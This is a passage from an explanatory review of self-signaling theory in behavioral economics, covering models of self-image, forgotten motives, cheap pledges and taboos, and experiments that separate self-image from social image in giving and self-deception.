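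As with social image, everyone does the deed if the weight rises to 1.6. Naive judges then all believe that their altruism is 0.9. Discounting judges learn nothing from the deed and still put their altruism at 0.5, but if they didn't do it, they would conclude that they were among the least altruistic people. They continue only because they fear that conclusion. Prelec and Bodner compare this to compulsive handwashing, in which people keep washing because not washing would prove to them that their hands are dirty, even though washing doesn't convince them that their hands are clean.

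Words can also serve as signals to oneself. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a doctoral student who, with nothing to show for about six years of work, announced over sherry that she would finish her dissertation within the year. A friend laughed that she never would, and she threw her drink in his face. Perhaps she believed her announcement. Or perhaps she knew her prospects were poor but could not bring herself to say so. Saying she would finish did little to convince even her, but saying she wouldn't would have left her in no doubt. Her anger fits the second reading better, since she would have had less reason to mind the joke if she had been sure of finishing.

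### Forgetting why one acted

Bénabou and Tirole give the other explanation, that people remember their good deeds but may forget their motives. For example, a neighbor who grumbled while helping someone move may later remember helping but not why.

Let λ now stand for the probability that a person will later remember their motive. (In the model of rewards, the same letter stood for the wish not to seem greedy.) A person who remembers the motive knows their own *v* whatever they did, so the deed makes no difference to their self-image. A person who has forgotten it has to judge by the deed, and having done it is then worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. This happens with probability 1 − λ, so in the uniform example the cutoff is

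*v*\* = 0.8 − 0.2(1 − λ).

| Probability of remembering the motive (λ) | Cutoff (*v*\*) | Share who act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 20% |

These figures are only an illustration, but the last row holds generally, since people who will remember their motives perfectly gain nothing by self-signaling.

Forgetting therefore plays the same role in self-image as visibility does in social image. For this to work, the person must forget only the motive and still remember the deed. A forgotten deed would do as little for self-image as a deed nobody heard about would do for social image.

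Bénabou and Tirole note that their model is mathematically equivalent to one in which people cannot tell their motives apart even as they act, since this is like forgetting them immediately. The two accounts would still differ about someone who kept an honest diary of their motives and reread it. The diary should weaken self-signaling if self-signaling depends on forgetting, but it should make little difference if people never had access to their motives, because they could not have written them down.

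Forgetting can also explain why people keep promises to themselves. In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) consider rules that nobody else enforces, such as jogging twice a week or writing five pages a day. Someone who breaks such a rule will later remember the lapse better than the strength of the temptation, and may conclude that they have little willpower. Resisting the next temptation then seems less worthwhile, because they expect to give in eventually. The fear of setting this precedent can be enough to make them keep the rule.

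People can also become too strict with themselves. In an experiment by Kivetz and Simonson that Bénabou and Tirole cite, participants chose the prize they would receive if they won a lottery. When the alternative was credit for groceries, 92 percent preferred cash. But about 25 percent chose a treat, such as a massage or a gourmet meal, over cash of equal or greater value, although they could have bought the treat with the cash. They said they would otherwise have spent the cash on something sensible like the rent.

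### Cheap promises, taboos and escalating commitment

If people want good news about themselves, they should look for easy ways to get it, such as promising a good deed that they will probably never have to do. Suppose that people in the uniform example can make a binding pledge to do the deed if called on, which happens with probability *p*. A lower *p* reduces the expected cost of pledging, but the pledge still shows what they are willing to do. The cutoff becomes 0.8 − 0.2/*p*. If people are certain to be called on, 40 percent of them pledge. With an even chance, 60 percent do, and with a chance of one in four, everyone does.

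Bodner tested this idea with pledges to charity. Prelec and Bodner report that participants who considered themselves insufficiently altruistic were relatively more generous when they were less likely to have to pay. Delay should have a similar effect, because a resolution to do good next year improves a person's self-image today, while the sacrifice comes later. When the time comes, the sacrifice feels larger and the person may back out.

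Self-signaling can also make people refuse to think about certain choices. Bénabou and Henkel's examples are weighing the costs and benefits of being disloyal to one's group, and questioning one's faith. Considering such a choice can suggest to people that their own loyalty or faith is weak, because a truly loyal or devout person would have no reason to consider it.

To see how strong such a taboo can be, suppose that someone holds a sealed envelope containing an offer of money to betray a friend. The offer is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 0.5, and the value the person places on loyalty to the friend is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Half of all people value their loyalty at less than 0.5 and might gain by looking. Suppose also that people put a weight of 0.4 on seeing themselves as loyal and will remember only whether they looked. Looking then lowers the value of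 their self-image by 0.2. Someone who places no value on loyalty gains 0.25 on average by looking, so they open the envelope, but for most others the gain is too small. Only about 5 percent of people look, and the rest stay loyal without learning how much they were offered.

Commitment can escalate when a good self-image becomes more valuable the more a person has invested in it. Someone with many friends at an animal shelter has more reason to want to be a person who cares about animals, because such a person can expect to enjoy spending time there. So they take on more shifts, which gives them more friends at the shelter and more evidence that they care. In the uniform example, if such ties raise the weight on self-image from 0.4 to 0.8, the share of people who do the deed rises from 40 to 60 percent. Bénabou and Henkel mention workaholism and political activism as examples, and warn that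 people can end up worse off.

Discounting judges, for example, do extra good deeds that take effort but, as with social image, do not raise the average estimate of their altruism. With a weight of 0.4 on self-image, people whose *v* is between 0.6 and 0.8 do the deed at an average loss of 0.1. Their deeds benefit others and, with personal rules, may also benefit their own future.

### Why the insecure should signal most

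The surer people are of their own type, the less they can learn about it from their actions. In the uniform example, someone who already knew their altruism to within a range of 0.2 from experience would gain only 0.04 in self-image from doing the deed, instead of 0.2. This fits the zeal of recent converts. Bénabou and Tirole similarly find that people with little confidence in their willpower, who treat every small decision as a test of it, are more likely to follow compulsive rules, especially if they can't easily check whether their past excuses were genuine.

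Taken literally, the argument implies that people should care less about such tests as they grow older, because one more deed adds little to a lifetime of evidence. Prelec and Bodner know of no evidence that this happens. In their formal example, they avoid the problem by assuming that people make each choice as if they had forgotten the earlier ones. They defend this by noting that people often give too much weight to their latest performance, such as a bad lecture. That is plausible, but it is a separate assumption about how people learn and does not follow from a model of accurate learning.

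It also isn't clear how insecurity and escalating commitment fit together. Years of volunteering make people surer that they are generous, which should weaken their wish to prove it, but also give them more to lose, which should strengthen that wish. Unless researchers can measure both effects, the theory can explain a veteran volunteer who does ever more as well as one who cuts back.

### The Calvinist and the last cigarette

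Even if people do act to get good news about themselves, doing so may be a mistake. In *Decision Analysis from a Neo-Calvinist Point of View*, Prelec (2011) discusses the old example of the Calvinists, who believed that God had decided before their birth whether to save them and that nothing they did could change this. Calvin's Geneva regulated even dress and haircuts, although one might expect people with these beliefs to relax about their behavior.

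In the sociologist Max Weber's account, good works could not earn salvation but were a sign of it, and so relieved believers' fear of damnation. Because the sign was a whole life of good conduct, a believer could not make up for a lapse with extra effort later, as someone who thought good works earned salvation might.

The same reasoning applies to a smoker who is trying to quit, an example Prelec takes from Monterosso and Ainslie. If an angel told her that she would smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she did today, she would have no reason to refuse a cigarette now. If the angel told her that she would never smoke again after today, one cigarette would do no harm. She has a reason to refuse only if she doesn't know which is true.

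Prelec adds numbers to the example. Suppose the angel has whispered the answer, and it affects the smoker's craving although she cannot recall it. Learning that she will never smoke again is worth 2 to her. The cigarette is worth 1 if she is destined to quit and 3 if she is destined to smoke forever, perhaps because the same appetite drives both today's craving and her future smoking. She refuses the cigarette if she is destined to quit, since 2 is more than 1, and smokes it otherwise, since 3 is more than 2. Her choice therefore reveals her future perfectly but does not affect it.

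If the good news were worth 8 and she thought the two futures equally likely, she would refuse the cigarette in either case, so she would learn nothing from refusing. Refusing would leave her with an even chance of having quit, which is worth 4, while smoking would prove that she hadn't. Prelec sees the same asymmetry in Calvinism, where a sinful life proved damnation but a virtuous one did not guarantee salvation.

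In *A Response to Prelec*, the philosopher Luc Bovens disagrees that such reasoning could be good advice. He distinguishes between observing an action and intervening to bring it about. His example is a bush in California that needs water to flower. In winter it almost always rains and people leave their sprinklers off, and in summer it almost never rains and people turn them on. Rain alone gives the bush a five-in-six chance of flowering, and the sprinkler alone gives it one in six. With both it is certain to flower, and with neither it has no chance.

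If the sprinkler is on, it is probably summer, and the bush has only about a one-in-six chance. If it is off, it is probably winter, and the chance is about five in six. Seeing the sprinkler on is therefore bad news. But turning it on raises the chance by one sixth in either season, so leaving it off would be a mistake, since that cannot make it winter.

Bovens argues that the Calvinist who gives up a harmless pleasure makes the same mistake, and so does the smoker who refuses a single cigarette. These cases have the structure of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory about whether to choose an action for what it indicates or for what it causes. Bovens accepts that the model may describe how people behave, but thinks that a rational person should choose an action for what it causes.

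He allows two exceptions. One cigarette might weaken the smoker's resolve and so affect whether she smokes in future. And the Calvinist's peace of mind depends on what he believes about his salvation, so the peace of mind he loses by sinning may outweigh what he gains from the sin.

These exceptions cover most of what economists mean by self-image. A person who wants to feel generous causes that feeling by giving, at least if they take the gift at face value or forget why they made it. Someone who keeps a personal rule for fear of losing faith in their willpower is also thinking about a real consequence. Bovens's criticism applies to people who want the trait itself. Participants in the cold-water experiment who wanted only to have healthy hearts had no reason to hold out for longer or shorter than they naturally would, but those who wanted to go home reassured did, as long as they didn't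 notice what they were doing.

Bovens's distinction may also help to explain when people fail to notice. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, proposed that people deceive themselves when a situation lets them treat a deliberate act as something they merely observed. In four experiments, participants followed dots as quickly as they could, after hearing that speed was a sign of either above-average or below-average intelligence. The researchers found self-deception when feedback on performance was vague, but not when it gave precise values.

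### Habit, consistency and rules

Other motives could produce much of the same behavior. People repeat good deeds out of habit, and many like to be consistent. Some may follow a moral rule without needing to learn anything about themselves. Bénabou and Henkel describe a model by Brekke and colleagues from 2003 in which people compare what they do with what would be best for society if everyone did it, and lose self-esteem if they fall short. If this loss is fixed at 0.2 for not doing the deed, then in the uniform example everyone with a *v* above 0.6 does it, as with self-signaling.

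Researchers therefore cannot tell the theories apart from a single observation of how many people do a good deed. But in Brekke and colleagues' model, people lose self-esteem for what they do, regardless of how sure they are of their character or whether they will remember their motives. If self-signaling is at work, both should matter, and a good excuse should protect a person's self-image even if it doesn't change what would be best for everyone to do.

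Habit is a poor explanation for what people do in an unfamiliar task, such as putting a hand in cold water after exercise. A wish for consistency is harder to rule out, because it may affect people as soon as they make a first choice. Its predictions differ from those of self-signaling mainly after bad behavior, when someone who wants to be consistent should go on behaving badly, while someone who wants to restore their self-image may try to do better.

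### Self-deception with Korean characters

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec tested self-signaling with an unfamiliar task in which deceiving oneself cost money. They asked 85 Princeton students who could not read Korean to classify 100 Korean characters as more "male-like" or "female-like". Students earned 2 cents each time they agreed with the majority of an earlier group. Their answers showed how each character looked to them when they had no reason to prefer either answer.

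The students then saw the same characters in a different order. They guessed whether each one would be male or female before it appeared, then classified it again after seeing it. They earned 2 cents for each correct guess and 2 cents for each correct classification, but did not learn how well they were doing until the end. The order was random, so a guess could be right only by luck. A student who had guessed "male" and then saw a character that looked female could admit the error or decide that the character looked male after all. Deciding that it looked male would not make the guess correct, and the student would probably lose the 2 cents for classification.

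The researchers also offered a $40 bonus to the three best performers. For some students, the bonus depended on the accuracy of their classifications, and for the others it depended on the accuracy of their guesses. Students in the second group had more reason to want to believe they had guessed well.

In the model, a student who fully discounts their own motives will confirm every guess once the weight on good news exceeds twice the ratio of the reward for a correct classification to the reward for a correct guess. They do so even though it leaves their beliefs unchanged, because admitting an error would be worse. Raising the reward for guessing should therefore increase self-deception, and raising the reward for classifying should reduce it.

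The researchers counted an answer as self-deceptive if the student changed their original classification to match the guess. Students sometimes change their minds for no particular reason, so the researchers compared these cases with those in which the student changed a classification that had already matched the guess.

| | Bonus for classifying | Bonus for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the classification to match the guess | 18.3% | 23.4% |
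| Changed the classification although it had matched the guess | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Difference | 6.6 points | 14.8 points |
| Students with statistically significant self-deception | 53% | 73% |

Students in both groups favored their guesses, and more strongly when the bonus depended on guessing. The 30 students with the strongest bias had been the most accurate at first, classifying 66.2 percent correctly, so they were not simply careless. Their accuracy fell to 62.8 percent in the second round, which cost them about 7 cents each in classification payments.

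The students also rated their confidence in each classification from 1 to 5. Students with a moderate bias became more confident after confirming a guess, although the guess contained no information and so should not have made them more confident. The gain was greatest for those who confirmed about 65 percent of their guesses. The most biased students, who confirmed 76 percent on average, gained no confidence from confirming a guess, but there was some evidence that they lost confidence when they admitted an error.

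Mijović-Prelec and Prelec interpret this as evidence for both kinds of judge. Someone who seems to guess right a little more than half the time can take that success rate at face value. A rate of three out of four is implausibly high, so the most biased students probably discounted it and kept confirming their guesses to avoid ruling out the bonus. This interpretation is reasonable, but the researchers did not measure how aware the students were of their bias.

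The comparison between the two bonuses is less decisive than it looks, because every student was eligible for one of them. If people just like to stick to what they have said, they would do so less when a bonus made accurate classification more valuable, which would produce the same difference between the groups. A third group with no bonus would have helped to show whether the hope of winning increased self-deception or the reward for accuracy reduced it. The pattern in the confidence ratings is harder to explain by a desire for consistency alone. Even so, these students wanted good news about winning $40, and people may try more or less hard to believe that they are generous.

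## Experiments that separate self-image from social image

Testing whether people do good deeds to think well of themselves is harder than testing for self-deception about a prize, because a participant who gives money away in an experiment may also want to impress the researchers.

### Why the two motives are hard to separate

Researchers usually need to know what participants chose in order to pay them. Grossman and Levy (2024) point out in *It’s not you (well, it is a bit you), it’s me* that laboratory participants often reveal their decisions when they sign a receipt for their earnings. Participants may also guess what result the researchers want and try to provide it. Even when nobody can find out what they chose, participants may doubt this or imagine how they would feel if someone found out.

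Being watched can also affect self-image, because it makes people pay attention to what they are doing. Suppose that in the uniform example, where the deed costs 0.8, 40 percent of people do it in private and 60 percent in public. People might put a weight of 0.4 on self-image, with an audience adding a weight of 0.4 on social image. But the figures would be the same if people didn't care what the audience thought and being watched doubled the weight on self-image. The private figure is ambiguous too, because 40 percent of people would also do the deed without any concern for self-image if it cost only 0.6.

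Researchers can remove observers from an experiment, but they cannot stop participants from knowing what they did. Most of the experiments therefore change something that should affect one motive, self-image or social image, but not the other.

Bénabou and Henkel describe several precautions. In a double-blind experiment, nobody, including the researchers, can link a choice or a payment to a person. A placebo version keeps the structure of the task but removes its bearing on self-image, so confusion and inattention should affect both versions equally. Some researchers also check whether a wish to please affects the results by telling a random group of participants what result they expect, which usually changes little.

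Bénabou and Henkel describe an experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues that addresses doubts about anonymity. The researchers offered Pakistani men about a fifth of a day's wage to anonymously tick a box expressing gratitude to the US government. Between 25 and 33 percent refused. Fewer refused when the researchers made the choice public. Fear of exposure is therefore a poor explanation for the anonymous refusals, because it should have led more men to refuse in public. The men may still have refused on principle rather than to protect their self-image.

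### Making a good deed cheaper

Self-signaling predicts that people will choose to give more when their choice only sometimes takes effect, because they can still see themselves as generous while expecting to pay less.

The effect on social image depends on what observers find out. Suppose that people in the uniform example have an image weight of 0.4 and that the deed does not happen whenever their choice does not count. The table shows the share who choose to do the deed.

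| What the observer learns | Choice always counts | Choice counts one time in three |
|---|---|---|
| The choice | 40% | 80% |
| The choice, but only when it counts | 40% | 40% |
| Only whether the deed happened | 40% | 35% |

In the last case, giving falls because an observer cannot tell a selfish person from an unlucky generous one. People signaling to themselves always know what they chose, so the first row applies to them whatever others learn.

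Zachary Grossman used this difference to test the two motives in *Self-Signaling Versus Social-Signaling in Giving*. Participants divided money with another person, and their choice had either a 100% or a one-in-three chance of taking effect. According to Bénabou and Henkel, citing the 2015 version, generous choices were slightly more common when they were less likely to count, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Grossman found stronger evidence of social signaling, particularly after excluding people who were probably selfish regardless of circumstances.

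One possible reason for the weak result is that uncertainty also gives people an excuse, because they can think the gift might not have gone through anyway. Regner and Matthey (2021), in *Actions and the Self*, looked for both responses among 128 students in Germany. In each pair, both students started with €10. The first could send some of theirs to the second, the researchers tripled that amount, and the second decided how much to return. Students chose what they would return if the payment was certain to arrive and if it had a 10 or 20 percent chance of failing, in which case they would keep the money. Half also made this choice for a 50 percent chance of failure.

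Eleven students never returned anything. Of the others, 41 returned less when the payment might fail, 21 returned more and 55 returned the same amount. The average return fell by about €0.25 when the chance of failure was 10 percent and by about €0.69 when it was 50 percent. If the increases and decreases are both real responses, they could largely cancel out in an experiment like Grossman's.

Yet it is unclear how many of the 21 students were signaling to themselves. Each student made at least 15 decisions, and Regner and Matthey classified the students by whether their changes added up to more or less than zero, so a few careless answers could put someone in either group. The students who returned less might also have hoped that the other person would blame bad luck.

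A larger experiment found that the chance of a choice counting had no effect on average giving. In *Paying £1 or nothing in dictator games* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat, 2024), 1,195 people online chose how to divide £1 with someone else, and their choices took effect for certain, with a one-in-ten chance, or never. The study was designed to test whether real money matters, rather than self-signaling, but a strong wish to see oneself as generous at little expense should have raised giving when the choice was less likely to count. With only £1 at stake, though, giving already cost little, and a hypothetical gift may not convince people that they are generous.

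Other studies have found that people are more generous when their choices are hypothetical. Bénabou and Henkel describe one by Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter in which people said they would pay more to protect endangered animals when the question was hypothetical than when they would have to pay. Their answers for a restaurant voucher, which served as a placebo, did not differ significantly between the two conditions. This is good evidence that concern for image inflates hypothetical generosity, but participants may have cared about how the researchers saw them rather than how they saw themselves.

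Fundraisers can also ask people to commit part of a bonus before they know whether they will get it. Kellner, Reinstein and colleagues (2015) note in *Giving and Probability* that self-signaling predicts more giving when people commit beforehand than when they decide afterwards. Theories in which people mind giving up money more once they think of it as theirs predict the same difference, so more giving beforehand would not by itself show that self-image was the reason.

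### Facing oneself

A researcher can make people think about themselves more, instead of making the signal cheaper. In *Facing Yourself*, Falk (2017) offered 287 students in Bonn €8 to let another participant receive a painful but medically harmless electric shock. They decided alone, behind a curtain. Some saw a live webcam video of their own face on the screen, and Falk told them that nobody else could see it and that the computer would not store it.

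| What was on the screen | Students | Share who chose the shock |
|---|---|---|
| No video | 94 | 72% |
| A television newsreader | 98 | 68% |
| The student's own face | 95 | 54% |

Falk included the newsreader to rule out the possibilities that any video might distract people and that any pair of eyes might make them feel watched. He chose a well-known presenter so that students would realize at once that the man on the screen couldn't see them. A gap as large as the one between this group and the students who saw themselves would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time.

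The newsreader condition does not rule out unease about the webcam, since some students may have doubted Falk's assurance that nobody was watching through it. A later version of the experiment helps address this concern because it also included a mirror, which cannot transmit anything. Bénabou and Henkel report that participants were significantly less likely to choose the shock with either the mirror or the live video.

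This is some of the best evidence that attention to oneself can change a moral choice when no one else is watching. But it does not show that people refused the money to learn something good about themselves. Seeing their own faces may have reminded them of a rule against hurting people, or made them expect to feel guilty.

Cueva and Dessí (2010), in *Charitable Giving and Self-Signaling*, tested a prediction more specific to learning, that self-signaling should matter most to people who are unsure whether they are generous. They found that drawing attention to self-image could more than double donations by people with medium self-confidence. A simple reminder of a moral rule would not obviously affect this group most.

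Grossman and Levy describe a field study in which an online opera ticket agent asked customers to donate to a charity for disadvantaged children. In one version, customers who didn't donate could tick a box that read "No, thank you" or one stating that they had already given. The boxes raised both the share who gave and the average gift. Customers were alone at their computers, so the boxes may have worked by making it harder for them to ignore their own refusal. They may also have alerted people who would otherwise have missed the request.

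### Making a good deed harder to forget

If people give so that they can later remember themselves as generous, they should give more when they expect to remember the gift. In the uniform example with a self-image weight of 0.4, suppose people will certainly forget their motives and have an even chance of remembering the deed. The cutoff is then 0.7, and 30 percent do the deed. If they were certain to remember it, 40 percent would do it.

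van der Weele and von Siemens (2020), in *Bracelets of pride and guilt?*, tested this by paying some participants to wear a bracelet as a reminder of what they had done. An abstract from 2014, under the title *Bracelets of Pride and Guilt?*, gives more detail about the design. Participants divided €20 between themselves and a charity, and some then had to wear the bracelet for two weeks. Only the wearer knew what it stood for. Participants who expected to wear it should therefore have given more, but the researchers found no such effect. The 2020 paper covers two experiments and reports no evidence of self-signaling in either.

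The reminder may have been too weak. van der Weele and von Siemens found only some evidence that the bracelets made people expect to remember their decision better, and a choice about €20 may be easy enough to remember for two weeks without one. The bracelet might also have helped people remember their motives, which would make the gift less useful as a signal. And if people learn something good about themselves at the moment they give, as in Prelec and Bodner's model, a later reminder should make little difference. The result is therefore stronger evidence against Bénabou and Tirole's account of forgotten motives than against self-signaling in general.

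When people have a practical reason, they can use spending to pass on information that their later selves may have forgotten. In a 2019 experiment by Hong, Huang and Zhao, which Bénabou and Henkel describe, participants saw the chances of success for 20 projects and could spend money on each one, though this did not affect its chances. Two weeks later, they had to decide how much continuing each project was worth to them. Some knew from the start that they would be reminded only of what they had spent, while others would also be reminded of the chances. Many more people in the first group spent money, and they spent more on the better projects. However, their spending passed on information about the projects rather than about their own character.

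### Changing what a choice reveals

Researchers can also keep the choice and the audience the same while changing what the choice implies about a person. Before a public vote on whether to ban the dehorning of cattle, Mechtenberg and colleagues told a random half of their participants that people who harm animals also tend to harm humans. They told the other half that empathy with animals is unrelated to empathy with humans. Neither message was about what dehorning does to cattle. Bénabou and Henkel report that people in the first group were more likely to say they intended to vote for the ban, and later that they had.

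This is close to what self-signaling theory requires, since a vote for the ban had become better evidence of kindness. However, the researchers had to rely on what people told them, and someone who had just read that opponents of the ban might be cruel to humans had a new reason to hide their opposition from a surveyor.

Henkel and Zimpelmann used the same idea with investments. Many people think of stockholders as greedy. Participants learned how much ten stockholders and ten other people had given to charity. The researchers drew these people at random, so some participants saw more generous stockholders than others did. The less the stockholders had given compared with the others, the less likely participants were to choose stocks for themselves. The donations of ten strangers are unrelated to what a stock will earn, so self-image is a more natural explanation than profit.

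### Naming a price in private

Gneezy and colleagues (2012) looked for self-image in ordinary purchases where buyers could pay what they wanted. Bénabou and Henkel summarize three of their experiments:

- When buyers learned that half of what they paid would go to charity, those who bought paid more, but fewer people bought.
- More people bought at a fixed discount than when they could name their own price.
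- Buyers paid less when they had to hand the money to the seller than when they paid anonymously.

In the first two experiments, people gave up a chance to buy something at a price of their own choosing. Ordinary economic reasoning cannot easily explain this, because they could have named a low price. But choosing a low price would make them feel stingy in a way that paying a low price set by the seller would not. Some may instead have declined because they disliked having to work out a fair amount, an objection that applies especially to the second experiment.

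The third result is the most surprising because a wish to impress the seller should have raised payments. Bénabou and Henkel suggest that social pressure made the price less informative about the buyer. Someone who pays well in private has better reason to feel generous than someone who pays well in front of the seller and may just be avoiding embarrassment. Savary and Goldsmith (2020) likewise reported that public recognition lowered giving, apparently because donors could learn less about themselves from a gift that also brought them credit.

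Recognition can also reduce giving through social image alone. Goette and Tripodi studied regular blood donors in Italy. Participants suspected that people who gave for public recognition wanted attention, and total donations were lower with recognition than after a simple request. A drop in giving therefore does not by itself show that self-image is the cause. Researchers would also need to know whether donors had begun to doubt their own motives or only expected others to doubt them.

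A field experiment in China by Dubé and colleagues avoids this problem because the purchases were private. A phone company texted customers offers of discounted movie tickets and promised some of them a donation to charity for each ticket sold. Without a donation, bigger discounts sold more tickets. With a moderate donation, sales rose and then fell as the discount grew. In a follow-up survey, fewer people gave "feeling good about myself" as a reason to buy when the discount was larger. This is the overjustification effect without an audience. Some customers may have wondered how the company could afford both a large discount and a donation, but that would explain the survey answers less well.

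### The feeling of being watched

Grossman and Levy took the opposite approach and added a feeling of being watched to a private decision. They recruited 960 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, where participants are anonymous to the researchers. Each person had $2 and chose a charity, for which the researchers set aside another $2. For every cent the person gave, the researchers gave one cent less, so the charity received $2 whatever the person did. Someone who only wanted to help the charity therefore had no reason to give.

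One group saw a gray circle while deciding. Another saw a video of real eyes that looked at them and down at the keyboard. A third group saw the eyes but could turn them off before deciding.

| | Gray circle | Eyes | Eyes with an off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 309 | 314 | 337 |
| Share who gave | 52% | 57% | 57% |
| Average gift | $0.25 | $0.33 | $0.34 |

People gave 25 cents on average without the eyes and about 8 cents more with them, but the eyes had no clear effect on how many people gave. Grossman and Levy conclude that self-image accounts for most of the giving, because most of it occurred even without the eyes.

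That conclusion assumes that self-image explains all of the first 25 cents. The design removes the wish to help the charity, but people could still have given out of habit, to save the researchers money, or for a warm glow unrelated to what the gift reveals. The extra 8 cents may not have come from social image either, since eyes can make people more self-conscious even if they know that nobody is there.

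The evidence for the 8 cents is also fairly weak. The researchers used one-sided tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the expected direction, and a test across all three groups fell just short of statistical significance. Earlier studies, which mostly used still pictures of eyes, had mixed results. One analysis of seven such studies found that eyes made more people give something but did not raise the average gift, the reverse of what happened here. According to Grossman and Levy, more recent reviews find that eyes reliably reduce bad behavior but do not reliably increase good behavior.

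In the third group, 59 percent turned the eyes off, yet they gave as much as those who left them on. Grossman and Levy suggest that the feeling of being watched persists once people have seen the eyes. But participants chose whether to turn the eyes off, so those who did may already have differed in generosity from those who didn't.

### When a real audience makes little difference

Hofmeier and Strang (2023), in *Image concerns and the dynamics of prosocial behavior*, found that even a real audience, rather than a simulated one, had surprisingly little effect. They also tested whether doing good in public changes how people see themselves and so leads them to give more in private.

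In the first experiment, 203 students in Bonn raised money for a children's charity by counting zeros in tables. Half of them worked while another student monitored their screen, and then had to report their total to that student in person. Afterwards, everyone opened an envelope containing €5 and could anonymously leave some of it for the charity. In the second experiment, 77 students did the key-pressing task that Ariely and colleagues had used at Princeton. Some knew they would have to announce their first result to the room. Everyone then repeated the task in private.

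| | Observed at first | Never observed |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised by counting zeros | €2.18 | €2.00 |
| Later private gift from the envelope | €1.30 | €1.03 |
| Pairs of key presses, first round | 837 | 876 |
| Pairs of key presses, private second round | 880 | 858 |

Only the first of these differences came close to statistical significance. The second experiment was large enough to detect an effect like the one at Princeton, but the Bonn students worked about as hard in private as the unpaid Princeton students had in public.

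Hofmeier and Strang suggest that their students already saw themselves as generous and so did not need an audience. That would fit a strong self-image motive, but also plain altruism or a wish to do the assigned task well. The lack of a lasting effect is less informative than it seems, because the audience hardly changed what students did at first, so they had little extra good behavior from which to learn about themselves.

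### Guilt in private and shame in public

Researchers can also separate the two motives by the emotions associated with them. A person who expects to feel guilty about a selfish act may avoid it even in private, while a person who is prone to shame may worry more about exposure. Regner (2021), in *What’s Behind Image?*, measured both tendencies in an online survey a week before 240 students took part in a laboratory experiment. Each student decided how much of €20 to give to another participant, under one of four conditions.

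| Condition | Average gift | Which tendency predicted larger gifts? |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance that a computer replaces the choice | €3.77 | Neither |
| Private | €5.37 | Guilt |
| An observer sees the gift | €6.37 | Neither |
| An observer sees the gift and can identify the giver | €7.32 | Shame |

Students who scored one standard deviation higher on guilt gave about €1.17 more in private. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on shame gave €1.16 more when the observer could identify the giver. Both differences are about a fifth of the average gift, and both estimates control for how much students cared about others' payoffs in general and what they thought the recipient expected.

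One would expect this pattern if self-image works through guilt and social image through shame. But the survey measures guilt by asking how people would feel about private misdeeds and shame by asking about public ones, so the result may only mean that people who worry about private misdeeds behave better in private.

The groups were also small, about 60 students each, and Regner looked at two emotions in four conditions. Regner had expected guilt to matter as well when an observer saw an anonymous gift, but it did not. When the observer could identify the giver, students prone to guilt gave slightly less, if anything, which no theory that simply adds self-image to social image predicts.

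The computer condition was meant to weaken the self-image motive by giving students an excuse for small gifts. However, the recipient could not tell whether a small gift had come from the student or the computer, so the excuse protected social image too. Some students may have used chance as an excuse to the recipient rather than to themselves, as in Andreoni and Bernheim's experiment.

### How large the self-image motive looks

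To compare the two motives, Bottan and colleagues (2025) asked a large representative sample of Americans to make hypothetical choices about income and status. They estimated that people valued feeling richer than others at most 19 percent as much as looking richer. Bénabou and Henkel suspect that the design understates the value of self-image, partly because participants had to make everyone else poorer to feel richer, which they may have disliked for other reasons. The desire to feel rich may also be much weaker or stronger than the desire to feel kind.

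Being watched by the experimenter seems to explain only a small part of people's generosity. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior*, a 2015 review, reports that people give away similar proportions of their money when no experimenter is present. Most of this giving could still be altruism. In a laboratory experiment by Crumpler and Grossman that removed altruism in the same way as Grossman and Levy's, people gave about 20 percent of their money, compared with 12.5 percent online. The review adds that such giving fell when other researchers controlled for concern about the experimenter's welfare. The giving that remains reflects habit and the joy of giving as well as self-image. But a gift that does the charity no good is a weak sign of altruism, so self-image may matter more for ordinary donations.

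Confusion is a problem even in simple tasks. Koppel and colleagues, cited by Bénabou and Henkel, found that 22 percent of participants misunderstood important aspects of the dictator game. Exley and Kessler studied experiments in which many people choose not to learn how their decision affects someone else. They used a placebo version to subtract the effects of confusion and motives unrelated to self-image, and attributed 19 to 34 percent of the avoidance to self-image.

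## How people protect their self-image without behaving well

People who want to think well of themselves can do good deeds, but they can also avoid learning how their choices affect others, find excuses for selfish choices, or forget having made them. These strategies, unlike moral licensing, don't require doing a good deed first. To the extent that they work, concern for self-image changes what people believe about their behavior without changing the behavior much.

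### The hidden-payoff game

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested how people behave when they can avoid knowing whether they are being selfish. In each pair of participants, a dictator chose between two options. The dictator always received $6 from option A and $5 from option B. The recipient's payment from each option depended on which of two versions of the game the pair was playing.

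| | If interests conflict | If interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 for the dictator, $1 for the recipient | $6 for the dictator, $5 for the recipient |
| Option B | $5 for each | $5 for the dictator, $1 for the recipient |

Of the 19 dictators who knew that their interests conflicted with the recipient's, 14 (74 percent) chose B, giving up a dollar so that the recipient would get four dollars more.

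Another 32 dictators knew only that the two versions were equally likely. They could click a button to find out which one they were playing. Clicking was free, and the recipient would not learn whether they had done it. Only 18 (56 percent) clicked. Of the 14 who did not, 12 (86 percent) chose A. Sixteen of the 32 dictators were playing the version in which their interests conflicted with the recipient's, and only six of those 16 chose B.

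Someone who would gladly give up $1 to get a stranger $4 should always click, because clicking reveals whether the sacrifice is needed. A purely selfish person has no reason to click or to avoid clicking. Not clicking makes most sense for people who, if they knew the stranger would benefit, would give up the $1 only to avoid looking selfish to themselves or to someone else.

These groups were small, and clicking took a little extra time and effort. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment on the original paper, Larson and Capra (2009) removed that extra time and effort by replacing the button with two paper folders. Dictators had to open either the one that showed the recipient's payoffs or the one that hid them. Fifty-three percent opened the folder that hid them, and all of these people then chose A. When the payoffs were known, 78 percent had chosen B. This experiment was even smaller,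 with 54 students, half of them dictators.

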